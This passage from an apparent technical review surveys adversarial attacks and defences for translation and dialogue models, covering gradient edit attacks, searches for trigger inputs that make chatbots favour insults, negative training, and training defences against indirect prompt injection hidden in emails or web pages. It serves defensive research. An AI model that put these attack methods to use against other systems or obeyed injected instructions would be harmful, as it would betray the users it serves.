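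Five kinds of edit should leave the reply alone, such as swapping neighbouring words or paraphrasing. Two should change it: adding "not" to the first verb, and replacing a word with its antonym, so that "install" becomes "uninstall". For the first group, Niu and Bansal trained on the edited message paired with the original reply, as in ordinary noise training. For the second group that pairing is wrong, so they used a loss that pushes the two cases apart. With $s$ the original message, $a$ the edited one and $t$ the original reply, the model minimises

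$$-\log P(t\mid s)+\max\big(0,\;M+\log P(t\mid a)-\log P(t\mid s)\big)$$

with a margin $M$ of 0.1. The second term vanishes once the reply is about 11% more probable after the original message than after the edited one. That is a small gap for a whole sentence. Still, among the defences covered here this is the only loss that deliberately lowers the probability of a particular output. The output it discourages is the normal reply, though, and not one an attacker would want.

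| Edit to the message | Normal training, edited test | Trained on the edit, edited test | Trained on the edit, normal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Drop common words | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Replace words with paraphrases | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Paraphrase whole sentences | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
| Add "not" | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
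| Antonyms | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

In the last two rows, a lower score on edited messages is better, because a model that understood the change would stop giving the original reply. Before the extra training, neither edit changed VHRED's score significantly, and Niu and Bansal conclude that the model ignored the change in meaning. Its replies did change somewhat, but adding "not" to reverse the meaning changed them about as much as swapping neighbouring words. The average similarity between replies before and after the edit was 0.69 for "not" and 0.71 for the swap.

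Training on all five harmless edits together gave the best score on normal messages, 6.74. Human judges preferred that model's replies in 49% of comparisons and the baseline's in 28%. The tests ran each defended model only on normal messages and the edit it trained on, so they give no evidence of protection against other edits. Splitting words into fragments raised VHRED's score on messages with grammar errors from 5.60 to 5.86 without any training on edits.

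A second experiment shows that a dialogue model can pass a random-noise test because it ignores the language. In the CoCoA task, two bots with separate private databases chat until they find the one entry they share. They succeeded 94% of the time with the original messages, and 95% after Niu and Bansal replaced every word except names and other database items with a random one. Substituting misleading names cut success to 77% and required no search or access to the model.

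Niu and Bansal wrote their edits without looking at the model's output, and no one in this work tried to obtain a particular reply. By contrast, He and Glass searched for inputs that favour a particular insult.

### How current LLM translators handle noisy input

The drop from 42.54 to 17.42 occurred in models trained on a few hundred thousand sentences and should not be generalized to translators in use today. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared older systems with recent multilingual models and LLMs, and found the recent ones far more robust to many kinds of noise, even when both did equally well on clean text. None of the open models they studied used a technique designed for robustness.

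More recent scores are consistent with this, though noise still lowers quality somewhat. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) reports English-to-Czech results on xCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality on which 1 is best. NLLB is Meta's 2022 encoder-decoder translation model, and the other three models are LLMs.

| English source | NLLB-200 (3.3B) | TranslateGemma (27B) | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
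|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrased | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Random word fragments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Random common words | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With random word fragments, NLLB lost 0.23 and the LLMs lost between 0.11 and 0.13. The losses were smaller for English-to-German, 0.17 for NLLB and 0.06 for the LLMs. Some of the loss may come from the measure, which scores translations of text that no longer makes full sense. Like BLEU, it is also an average, so a few reversed meanings can go unnoticed.

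LLMs are less robust to typos on other tasks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), performance fell on every type of task as the typo rate rose. Mathematical reasoning declined most, while Qwen models were nearly unaffected by a 10% typo rate when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

LLMs also tolerate errors in the instructions they receive. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that models still frequently produced a valid translation from misspelled requests at error rates of 70% and above, where a person could no longer read the request. This helps careless users, but it may also help an attacker who hides a command in the source text. A badly misspelled command would probably still work, and a filter that searches for known phrases would miss it.

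## Adversarial training tested against untargeted gradient attacks

The tests in the previous section used errors that were not designed to harm the model's output. Other teams trained models on edits chosen to do damage, and some also attacked the trained models. In all of these tests, the attacker aimed only to lower translation quality.

### One edit in every word

Ebrahimi and colleagues defended the character-level translation models they had attacked. For every training batch, they used the model's gradients to pick one harmful edit for each word: a flip (replacing a character), an insertion, a deletion or a swap of two neighbouring characters. Picking all the edits at once, in a one-shot attack, kept training to three times its usual length. They used the four kinds of edit in the proportions found in lists of real misspellings, where these edits account for 70% of the misspellings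 in French, 80% in German and 64% in Czech.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that they needed to train translation models on clean sentences as well as adversarial examples to keep a good score on clean text, whereas studies of image classifiers had suggested training on adversarial examples alone. They also trained a further model, the ensemble, in which half of the adversarial examples were gradient-chosen edits and the other half were natural misspellings and words with all their letters scrambled. The table gives French-to-English BLEU scores. The noise-trained models in its second and third rows follow Belinkov and Bisk's training method.

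| Training | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Scrambled words | 36.06 | 18.54 | 8.31 | 36.10 | 8.76 | 7.14 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
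| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Gradient-chosen edits lowered the undefended model's score by 32.18 points and the score of the model trained on them by 5.21. That training barely changed the model's score on clean text. On fully scrambled words, the gradient-trained model scored only 7.78, not much better than the undefended model's 4.75. Scrambling moves many letters at once, and the gradient-trained model had trained on one edit per word. The ensemble, which had trained on both gradient-chosen edits and scrambled words, was robust to both. The pattern was the same in the other languages. The gradient-trained German model scored 31.81 on clean text, 26.51 under attack and 7.75 on scrambled words, and the Czech model scored 25.53, 19.42 and 7.18.

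The scores in the last column are not directly comparable. For models trained on random noise, Ebrahimi and colleagues first applied that same noise to the test sentences and then added the gradient-chosen edits. The undefended, gradient-trained and ensemble models received the edits on clean sentences. Ebrahimi and colleagues considered this fair to models trained on different data, but it means that the 13.60 in the fourth row comes from words with two edits and the 31.94 below it from words with one. The harder test therefore explains some of the 18-point gap, but how much is unknown because they give no score for the random-edit model under gradient-chosen edits alone.

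On the gradient-trained model, edits chosen with gradients did hardly more damage than random ones (31.94 against 32.72). Training may have removed nearly all the harmful single edits, or it may have made the gradients a worse guide to those that remained. Adaptive attacks are meant to detect the second problem. The gradient estimate was rough even on the undefended model, and Ebrahimi and colleagues did not measure its accuracy again after training. They also had two stronger searches, which recompute the gradients after every edit, but ran neither on a defended model.

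### The targeted attacks that nobody reran

Ebrahimi and colleagues had built those stronger searches for their mute and push attacks, which remove or replace a chosen word. They tested these attacks only on undefended models. They had argued that loss of BLEU is a poor way to judge attacks on a system as brittle as a translator, yet their robustness table reports only loss of BLEU.

Their published examples suggest that the omission matters. In all five, the attack changes a single German word with at least two edits. It inserted two letters into "Auguste", making "Afuiguste", to remove a woman's name from the translation. It changed "verdammt" to "öberdammt" to remove a swear word, and made three edits to "Psychotherapeut" to get "psychopath" instead of "therapist". One-shot training makes one edit in each word, so it would never have produced any of these inputs. The 7.78 on scrambled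 words also suggests that resistance to single edits may not carry over to a word with several.

Either model might well have reduced the success of the targeted attacks, mute and push. A model that withstands the worst single edit should let an attacker gain less at each step of a longer search, and the ensemble had been trained on badly distorted words. Testing this would have taken little extra work, since the attacks, the models and the success measure already existed.

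Tests that damage the whole sentence are a weak substitute for tests of attacks on a single word. Under Wu and colleagues' stricter rules for removing a word, replacing about 32% of the sentence at random succeeded against their Transformer in only 10.6% of cases. Their gradient attack succeeded in 72.9% of cases and needed far fewer edits because it aimed them all at one word.

### Training on edits that keep the meaning

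Since edits that change the meaning teach a model wrong translations, Michel and colleagues tested whether adversarial training improves when the edits mostly preserve it. Their attack replaces three words in the source sentence, chosen to raise

$$\sum_{t}\log\big(1-P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x')\big),$$

which grows as the model becomes more likely to get the next word wrong. This differs from raising the ordinary training loss. If $p$ is the probability of the correct word, the gradient of each term with respect to that word's score has size $p$, whereas for the training loss it has size $1-p$. A word at 0.9 therefore weighs nine times as much as a word at 0.1, and the attack concentrates on words that the model still gets right.

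The unconstrained attack can replace a word with any other word in the vocabulary. For example, it changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?) to "construisant faire cela ?", with "building" in place of "why". A second version allows only the ten words with the most similar embeddings. The third, called CharSwap, swaps letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi", and requires the result to be outside the model's vocabulary. In attacks on the word-based LSTM, the altered source sentences had a chrF similarity to the originals of 83 to 87 with CharSwap and 70 to 74 with the unconstrained attack, where 100 means identical text.

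They trained this LSTM on unconstrained or CharSwap adversarial examples, either alone or weighted equally with clean sentences. Then they ran the CharSwap attack on every model. The table shows the percentage by which the attack lowered the chrF score of translations into English, so a smaller percentage is better.

| Training | Czech | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 24.11 | 24.94 | 23.60 |
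| Unconstrained examples only | 25.99 | 26.24 | 25.67 |
| Unconstrained and clean | 26.52 | 27.26 | 24.92 |
| CharSwap examples only | 16.46 | 17.19 | 15.72 |
| CharSwap and clean | 20.41 | 20.24 | 16.08 |

Training on CharSwap examples alone reduced the damage by about a third and left the clean French score almost unchanged (55.60 chrF against 55.67). Training on unconstrained adversarial examples made the models slightly more vulnerable in all six comparisons, and it also lowered the clean French score by 2.3 points when the training data included no clean sentences.

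This success is narrow. Michel and colleagues report no results for the other two attacks on the defended models, so their resistance to whole-word replacement, the method Seq2Sick uses, is unknown. A word-based model also receives every out-of-vocabulary word as the same unknown-word symbol, so CharSwap in effect blanks out three words, and the training teaches the model to translate sentences with missing words. When Lai and colleagues later added CharSwap examples to the training data of a Transformer that reads word fragments, its average score on English-to-German text with swapped neighbouring words fell from 17.22 to 16.24.

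An example from Michel and colleagues shows how a quality score can miss a successful mute. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the output changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." They present this attack as unsuccessful because the score against the reference "This is from July, 1969" did not fall. But the output no longer includes the month, so the attack would have succeeded for someone who wanted to remove "July". Michel and colleagues point out that their framework could cover keyword attacks if the scores also accounted for whether the keyword appears in the output and whether its translation appears in the source, but they tested only untargeted attacks.

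### Examples from a trained attacker

Gradient attacks run a new search for each sentence. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) instead trained a second network, the agent, to attack the translation model. The agent moves left to right through a source sentence, deciding whether to replace each word with one that has a similar embedding. A third network, the discriminator, estimates whether the altered sentence still matches the reference translation. The agent receives a penalty if the discriminator rejects every sentence in a batch. If some sentences survive to the end, the agent's reward grows with the relative fall in BLEU. Training the agent took about 30 hours on one graphics card.

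An untargeted attack can be as harmful as a targeted one, even though nobody chose the output. In one Chinese sentence, the agent replaced a suffix with another that Zou and colleagues describe as having the same meaning, and the translation changed from "the persons involved in the case are currently detained" to "the victim is currently detained".

As a defence, they made an altered copy of each of their 1.3 million training sentences, paired it with the original translation and continued training a Transformer on the mixture.

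| Chinese-to-English test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.06 | 43.60 |
| Altered by the agent | 35.48 | 40.31 |
| Separate test set | 11.27 | 11.73 |

The loss under attack fell from 8.58 points to 3.29, a reduction of 62%. However, the altered sentences came from the agent trained against the original model, and Zou and colleagues do not report training a new agent against the defended one. The first agent also had not found the most damaging inputs. An agent trained against a recurrent network lowered the same undefended Transformer's score by 10.92 points, compared with 8.58, although it may have changed more words. The 62% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the reduction.

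*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) tests two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning on models that match search queries to program code. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked examples preserved search quality and reduced the effect of attacks prepared in advance, but the model remained highly vulnerable when the attack ran directly on it. Training on attacked examples alone substantially weakened even this direct attack, but a standard measure of search quality dropped from 88.0 to 42.6. These numbers do not transfer to translation, because a code-search model outputs a similarity score rather than a sentence. Zou and colleagues did not examine the difference between attacks prepared in advance and attacks run directly on the fine-tuned model.

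### Round trips, and references that change with the source

Lai and colleagues instead allow edits that change the meaning and alter the reference to match. To find sentences that the model mistranslates, they use the same kind of round trip as in their noise tests. Let $f$ be the model under attack and $g$ a second model that translates in the opposite direction. For an altered sentence $x'$, the first score is

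$$d_{\text{src}}=\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}\big(x,g(f(x))\big)-\mathrm{BLEU}\big(x',g(f(x'))\big)}{\mathrm{BLEU}\big(x,g(f(x))\big)}.$$

If the clean sentence has a BLEU score of 50 after round-trip translation and the altered one has 30, then $d_{\text{src}}=0.4$. Either model could have caused the drop, so Lai and colleagues use a second score, $d_{\text{tgt}}$, to make the same comparison from the target side. They translate the output $f(x')$ back and then forward again, and compare the resulting BLEU score with the one for the reference translation. A small $d_{\text{tgt}}$ suggests that $g$ handled the output well and that $f$ made the mistake. They accept an example when $d_{\text{src}}>\beta$ and $d_{\text{tgt}}<\gamma$.

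To produce candidates, a masked language model, which fills in blanked-out text, replaces 20% of the phrases in the source. At each step the search picks the phrase whose replacement most harms the round-trip translation. A second masked model, which also sees the altered source, rewrites the matching phrase in the reference. The attack is black-box, since it uses only translations and no gradients, and it is mild. Lai and colleagues allowed only one candidate replacement per phrase, so the search could choose where to edit but not what to write. For Chinese-to-English they also set the threshold $\beta$ to 0.01, so a fall in round-trip BLEU from 50 to 49.4 is enough to pass.

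On Chinese-to-English text with 10% to 30% of the words deleted, swapped, repeated or replaced, training on adversarial pairs raised average BLEU by 0.70 to 1.91 points, depending on the kind of noise. Average BLEU on clean test sets rose by 0.76 points, so roughly half of the typical gain on noisy text was general improvement. For English-to-German, the change on noisy text ranged from −0.14 to 0.73 points, and the gain on clean text was 0.43. On Reddit comments from the 2019 robustness competition, adversarial training raised English-to-French BLEU from 35.02 to 36.36, while replacing phrases at random, without any attack, gave 35.64.

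Lai and colleagues ran their own attack only on the model that had not trained on the pairs, so the defended model's resistance to a deliberate attacker is unmeasured. The undefended model's BLEU score on the altered sentences was 8.0 with the strictest filter and 11.2 without the second test. Lai and colleagues offer this as evidence that the filter selects more harmful examples, but a language model partly wrote the references, and errors in them would also lower the score.

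Training on pairs with "oppose" in both the source and the reference may still be better for a model that faces targeted edits, because it rewards attention to the changed word. *Ignorance is Bliss* defends against the opposite kind of attack, which makes several changes to the source while keeping the translation the same. One of its two defences trains a Transformer not to give a clean sentence and its noisy counterpart the same translation.

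Adversarial text is also used to train speech translators. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) inserts the embeddings of attacked words into the internal representation of the matching speech, so no adversarial audio is needed. As in adversarial stability training, the aim is for the model to respond to the altered input as it does to the clean one.

### Output that changes in proportion to the input

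Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that modern translation models are only slightly vulnerable. They attacked two public Transformers, Marian and the multilingual mBART50. Their attacks included gradient-based word replacement, a method that trains extra layers to predict BLEU and then pushes the prediction down, and random character noise with no search.

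For each attack they measured two similarities, one between the original and altered source sentences and one between their translations. A strong attack would keep the first high and make the second low. For most settings the two fell together, which they describe as output degrading in direct proportion to the input. Character noise, the simplest attack, did best. On scales from 0 to 1, its best setting lowered the translation's chrF by 0.25 more than the source's, compared with 0.13 for the gradient attack. On two measures meant to capture meaning, no attack had a gap above 0.06. Proportional degradation therefore describes the changes in meaning much better than the changes in wording, where the translations changed more than the sources.

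Burnyshev and colleagues did not test a defence or give the attacker a target word. An attacker may still control the output when it changes only in proportion to the input. A push attack that alters one word of the source and one word of the translation lowers both similarities by about the same amount, so it counts as a failure on this measure, whatever the new word is. In an example that comes close to this, their gradient attack changed "miles to the gallon" to "miles to the ormoneon", and the Russian translation ended with "hormone" instead of "gallon". The rest of the sentence changed only slightly.

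Better untargeted attacks also weaken the conclusion. In the same year, Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran *TransFool* against the same two families of model. It shifts the embeddings of all the source words along the gradient, then maps each one to the nearest real word, using embeddings from a language model so that replacements fit the text. Most words map back to the original and a few change. An attack counted as successful if the translation's BLEU score fell below half its original value. *TransFool* succeeded on 57% to 74% of sentences in translation from English into French, German and Chinese, changing 8% to 14% of the word pieces. The nearest-neighbour attack from Michel and colleagues succeeded on 27% to 39%.

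Those rates overstate the damage somewhat because the reference translation stays fixed when the source changes. In one example, *TransFool* replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec", and a faithful translation would have lost points for writing "Québec". The French output also had a real error, since it dropped the statement that this place was the most eager.

Newer untargeted attacks need no visible errors. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to write text that is hard to translate. On data from the 2025 WMT competition, this text substantially lowered translation quality but had fewer grammatical errors than the original. A model trained with rewards from a single difficulty estimator did best only on that estimator, while rewards based on the COMET quality measure lowered scores on every metric. Adversarial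 training on misspellings and character edits would probably do little against such text, because it contains no corrupted words.

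## Negative training of dialogue models, tested by rerunning the targeted attack

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) searched for inputs that make a chatbot favour a malicious reply, fine-tuned the chatbot to make such replies less likely, and ran the search again on the fine-tuned model. Ebrahimi and colleagues had built targeted attacks on translation models but never ran them on the models they had defended.

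Negative training lowers the probability of a bad reply on the input that favours it. Unlike adversarial training, it does not need a correct output for that input, so developers can use it against free search.

### How the search finds a trigger input

He and Glass developed the search in 2018. For a target sentence $y$ of $m$ words, it looks for an input $x$ that minimises

$$L(x;y)=-\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)+\lambda R(x)$$

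$R(x)$ is the average negative log-probability of the input's words under a separate language model. With $\lambda=0$ the search can use any string of words, while $\lambda=1$ favours inputs that resemble ordinary messages.

The search starts from random words, or from a sentence drawn from the language model when $\lambda=1$. At each position in turn, it uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement words, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. It repeats these sweeps until one brings no improvement. Because the search can get stuck, He and Glass run it from several starting points. In 2018 they allowed up to 50 sweeps from each of 10 starts, but for negative training they cut this to 5 sweeps from each of 5 starts. For a 15-word input, the longest their models accept, this lowers the maximum from 750,000 model runs per target to 37,500.

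The attack had to test real words at every step. He and Glass first optimised the input as continuous vectors, with a penalty that pushed the vectors toward real words. This found inputs for 63.4% of a list of ordinary replies, but none of those inputs still worked after rounding to real words.

The trigger inputs can look harmless. For example, "ok give me a minute to see what you have in the first place" makes a model trained on Ubuntu technical-support chats favour the reply "no one will help you".

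### What counts as a hit

Let $T$ be the average log-probability that the model gives a word of real test dialogue. For the Ubuntu model of 2019, $T=-4.08$, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 59. He and Glass use two criteria for a target sentence:

$$\text{average hit: }\;\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\ge T$$

$$\text{minimum hit: }\;\min_{t}\,\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\ge T$$

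The average criterion is much easier to meet because common words can make up for a very unlikely one. Suppose a model gives the words of "i hate you" and the end-of-sentence marker probabilities of 0.3, 0.0005, 0.4 and 0.3. The average log-probability is −2.7, so the sentence is an average hit. It is not a minimum hit, because the log-probability of "hate" is −7.6. For both criteria, He and Glass also report a stricter version that accepts only plausible inputs, meaning those that resemble ordinary dialogue.

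A third criterion, the greedy hit, requires the model to output the exact target under greedy decoding. On Ubuntu and on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, the 2018 search got no greedy hits for 1,000 malicious sentences. On OpenSubtitles, a set of film dialogue that includes many insults, it got 3% with one type of model and 6.6% with the other. Liu and colleagues were therefore nearly right that the search fails to make a model output exact targets. Because greedy hits were rare, He and Glass designed negative training for chatbots that sample their replies.

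For sampling, the 2018 search found minimum hits for 16.7% of the malicious sentences on Ubuntu and 29.4% on OpenSubtitles, using models with attention. On Switchboard, it found minimum hits for only 0.1% but average hits for 20.8%. It found no hits of any kind for 500 random word sequences, so the attacker's choice was limited to fairly fluent sentences.

Removing insults from the training data would not have prevented most of the hits. More than 70% of the malicious sentences that the search hit on Ubuntu, under the minimum criterion and with plausible inputs, never appear in the training data, even within a longer sentence. He and Glass trace "i will kill you" to support staff talking about killing processes and to jokes such as "your mom might kill you".

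### Lowering the probability of the reply

Negative training starts from an expected risk. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if a pair of input and reply shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise the chance that the model produces such a pair, and the gradient of that risk is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{neg}}=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

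For malicious replies the algorithm departs from this formula. The inner average runs over replies drawn from the model, and such draws would almost never produce a reply that only just meets the threshold. He and Glass instead take each malicious target, search for a trigger input, and apply the update at full strength if the pair is a hit:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x_{\text{trigger}})$$

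They follow each such step with an ordinary training step on a real pair from the dialogue data, which preserves normal behaviour:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_{\text{pos}}\mid x_{\text{pos}})$$

The weight $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.1 for Ubuntu and 1 for the other two datasets. The two steps alternate until the pair is no longer a hit. The algorithm goes through the target list 20 times and searches for new trigger inputs each time.

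At first, this procedure damaged the models by lowering the probability of words frequent in the malicious list, such as "you", in ordinary sentences too. He and Glass therefore exempt six words (you, i, me, are, to, do) and the end-of-sentence marker from the negative step, so in "i hate you" only "hate" loses probability. The exemption helps less with insults made of everyday words. In the target "i do n't think i like you", the step still penalises "n't", "think" and "like", and only the ordinary training steps keep these words from losing probability in other sentences.

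The updates can also stop after making an insult only slightly less likely, because the minimum criterion requires just one word to fall below the threshold. For example, lowering the probability of an insult's least likely word from 0.020 to 0.016 ends the updates, even if the other words' probabilities don't change and the whole insult becomes only 20% less likely. He and Glass plot word probabilities for some OpenSubtitles targets, and nearly every word in the malicious sentences became less likely, so the real reductions were probably larger than this minimum. The hit rates don't measure the size of those reductions.

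### Hit rates before and after

He and Glass wrote 500 malicious sentences for training and another 500 for testing, with no overlap. They also trained a paraphrasing model to extend the training list to 1,000 and 2,500 sentences. The table gives the share of targets for which the search found a hit. The first three columns of figures come from free search, and the last comes from separately trained models that were attacked only with plausible inputs. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives a word of real dialogue, so lower is better.

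| Data and criterion | Training targets | Hits, training list | Hits, held-out list | Perplexity | Hits, held-out list, plausible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, minimum | None | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.49 | 5.2% |
| | 500 | 0% | 2% | 60.42 | 1.4% |
| | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 60.72 | 1% |
| | 2,500 | 0.04% | 0% | 62.11 | 0% |
| Switchboard, average | None | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.81 | 21% |
| | 500 | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.91 | 9.4% |
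| | 1,000 | 2.4% | 5% | 42.96 | 4% |
| | 2,500 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.51 | 1.6% |
| OpenSubtitles, minimum | None | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.81 | 13.6% |
| | 500 | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.90 | 6.6% |
| | 1,000 | 5.2% | 7% | 68.77 | 4.6% |
| | 2,500 | 4.8% | 6% | 74.07 | 3.6% |

Negative training on 2,500 targets eliminated all of free search's held-out hits on Ubuntu, 91% of them on Switchboard and 84% on OpenSubtitles. The paper's text gives 12.6% as the Ubuntu hit rate after negative training, which paraphrases then cut to 0%. In the results table, 12.6% is the rate before any negative training, and 500 targets without paraphrases had already cut it to 2%. The text also states that hit rates on the training lists fell below 5% everywhere, but on OpenSubtitles they were 5.8% and 5.2% with the two smaller lists.

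Perplexity rose by 4.4% on Ubuntu and 1.6% on Switchboard with the longest target list. On OpenSubtitles it rose by 10% with 500 targets, fell by 3% with 1,000 and rose by 5% with 2,500. This irregular pattern suggests that the runs varied a good deal by chance, so a single figure is weak evidence of how much negative training raises perplexity there. He and Glass report that the ten best beam-search replies before and after negative training overlapped by more than 90%.

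### Why rerunning the search mattered

The test ran a fresh search for trigger inputs on the fine-tuned model. Replaying the old inputs would have taken less compute but shown almost nothing, because training continued on each of them until it stopped being a hit. After 20 passes with 500 targets, the new search still found hits for 5.8% of the OpenSubtitles training list and 3.8% of the Switchboard list, because training against one input that triggers a sentence doesn't stop other inputs from triggering it.

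The held-out list also checks whether a model has learned about insults in general or has only suppressed 500 memorised sentences. On Switchboard, training on 500 targets cut hits from 27.8% to 3.8% on the training list but only from 27.6% to 13.4% on the held-out list, so the suppression was partly specific to the memorised sentences.

The held-out sentences are also very close to the training ones. The training list has "you are stupid" and "you shut up", and the held-out list has "you are so stupid" and "can you shut up". Half the Switchboard hits survived on sentences this similar, so negative training might do little against other kinds of malicious reply. In 2018 the search found a plausible message that favours the reply "what is your password", which could do more damage than an insult. The targets that He and Glass published in 2019 are insults, threats and discouraging remarks,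 and none asks the user for information.

### What a 0% hit rate leaves open

The search can fail to find a working input even when one exists. In 2018 He and Glass tested it on replies that their Ubuntu models had actually produced, so each reply had at least one working input. Under greedy decoding, the search found an input for 82.8% of these replies with the attention model and 65% with the other model. It succeeded 99.4% to 100% of the time on the easier task of finding minimum hits for replies sampled from the Switchboard and OpenSubtitles models. These results are for undefended models and the larger search budget. Nobody measured how often the search misses on a model after negative training, when the gradients may be less useful for finding the remaining inputs.

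He and Glass mention that larger search settings give slightly higher hit rates. Rerunning the attack with the 2018 budget, which allows up to 20 times as many model runs, would have been an obvious second test of the fine-tuned models. A different search would have been better still, because negative training had prepared the models for exactly the inputs that the original search finds. One option was the reverse dialogue generator of Liu and colleagues, which uses only a chatbot's replies, if it were trained afresh against each defended model. Another was to search for one phrase that works in many conversations, as is done to find universal toxicity triggers.

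The hit rate also depends on the threshold. In 2018, when He and Glass halved the probability required of each word, minimum hits on Ubuntu rose from 16.7% to 23.9% of malicious sentences, and average hits on Switchboard rose from 20.8% to 45%, so many malicious sentences had been just below the original threshold. They did not repeat this comparison after negative training, which pushes sentences below the threshold and then stops. A five-word reply with each word at half the threshold is 32 times less likely than one with each word at the threshold. An attacker who can send a message many times would still get the reply eventually, but the number of attempts needed is probably impractical.

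The hit rates therefore measure a raised chance of malicious replies, which is weaker than attacker control. The undefended Ubuntu and Switchboard models almost never output a malicious target on demand, and He and Glass did not count how often sampled replies contained one. Negative training removed this raised chance. The models were also small, with single-layer LSTMs of 600 units, and Switchboard supplied only 1.2 million words of training text.

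### Side effects of penalising outputs

The negative step specifies which reply should become less likely but not which should replace it. He and Glass encountered this problem when they used the same method to reduce boring replies. On Switchboard, 37.4% of the undefended model's greedy replies were the same sentence. In this case the bad examples were the model's own outputs, as the risk formula assumes. Negative training cut the share to 12.4% or 9.8%, depending on how strictly it penalised repetition.

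At first the models wrote long, ungrammatical replies, because every penalised sentence contains the end-of-sentence marker and the models had learned to avoid it. Scaling the marker's penalty to a tenth fixed this, while removing the penalty altogether made replies extremely short. People then compared 300 pairs of replies per dataset and preferred the negatively trained model more often than the baseline. On Switchboard they preferred it in 36.4% of pairs and the baseline in 18.3%, with the rest ties. He and Glass did not run this comparison for the models trained against malicious replies.

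### Training against injected instructions

Developers of large language models now use similar training to counter prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for a user, and the unwanted output is a reply that follows those instructions. Unlike a nonsense trigger, an injected text has a correct reply, the one the model would have given without the injection. Training can raise the probability of that reply while lowering the probability of the unwanted one.

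Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, show that the choice of loss matters a great deal. (Their first author is not the Chen who tested a filtered Llama chatbot.) Write $y_w$ for the wanted reply and $y_l$ for the one that follows the injection. A model's preference for the wanted reply, given input $x$, is

$$R(x)=\log P(y_w\mid x)-\log P(y_l\mid x)$$

Let $R_\theta$ be the preference of the model in training and $R_0$ that of the undefended model it started from. Meta-SecAlign, a defended model that some of the same researchers released in 2025, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

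$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-R_0(x_{\text{inj}})]\big)$$

where $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the injection, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta=0.1$. This rewards improvement over the undefended model, which is a poor standard when that model obeys injections. SecPO compares the trained model with the undefended model's preference on the clean input instead:

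$$\mathcal L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-R_0(x_{\text{clean}})]\big)$$

In an invented example, the undefended model has a preference of −50 on the injected input and 150 on the clean one. When the trained model's preference reaches −20, it still favours the injected reply, but the DPO loss is already down to 0.05. The SecPO loss is 17 at that point and falls to 0.05 only when the preference reaches 180. In training runs on the same data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted replies to about −400 and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

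Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed injections in the training data with stronger ones, found by searching against the current version of the model, as in negative training. Another language model rewrites each injection, a judge scores the results, and the best of 240 attempts goes into the training step. This took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They then reused the injections to train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6.

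Defences of this kind have generally held up far worse in adaptive retests than in their developers' first tests. The table gives Chen and colleagues' own figures for how often an attack succeeded. "New attacks" are attacks not used in training, and the figure for them is an average over three attacks, except in the last row.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign method | SecPO with adversarial training |
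|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed injections | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new attacks | 99.6% | 89.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, fixed injections | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, new attacks | 99.4% | 92.6% | 9.2% |
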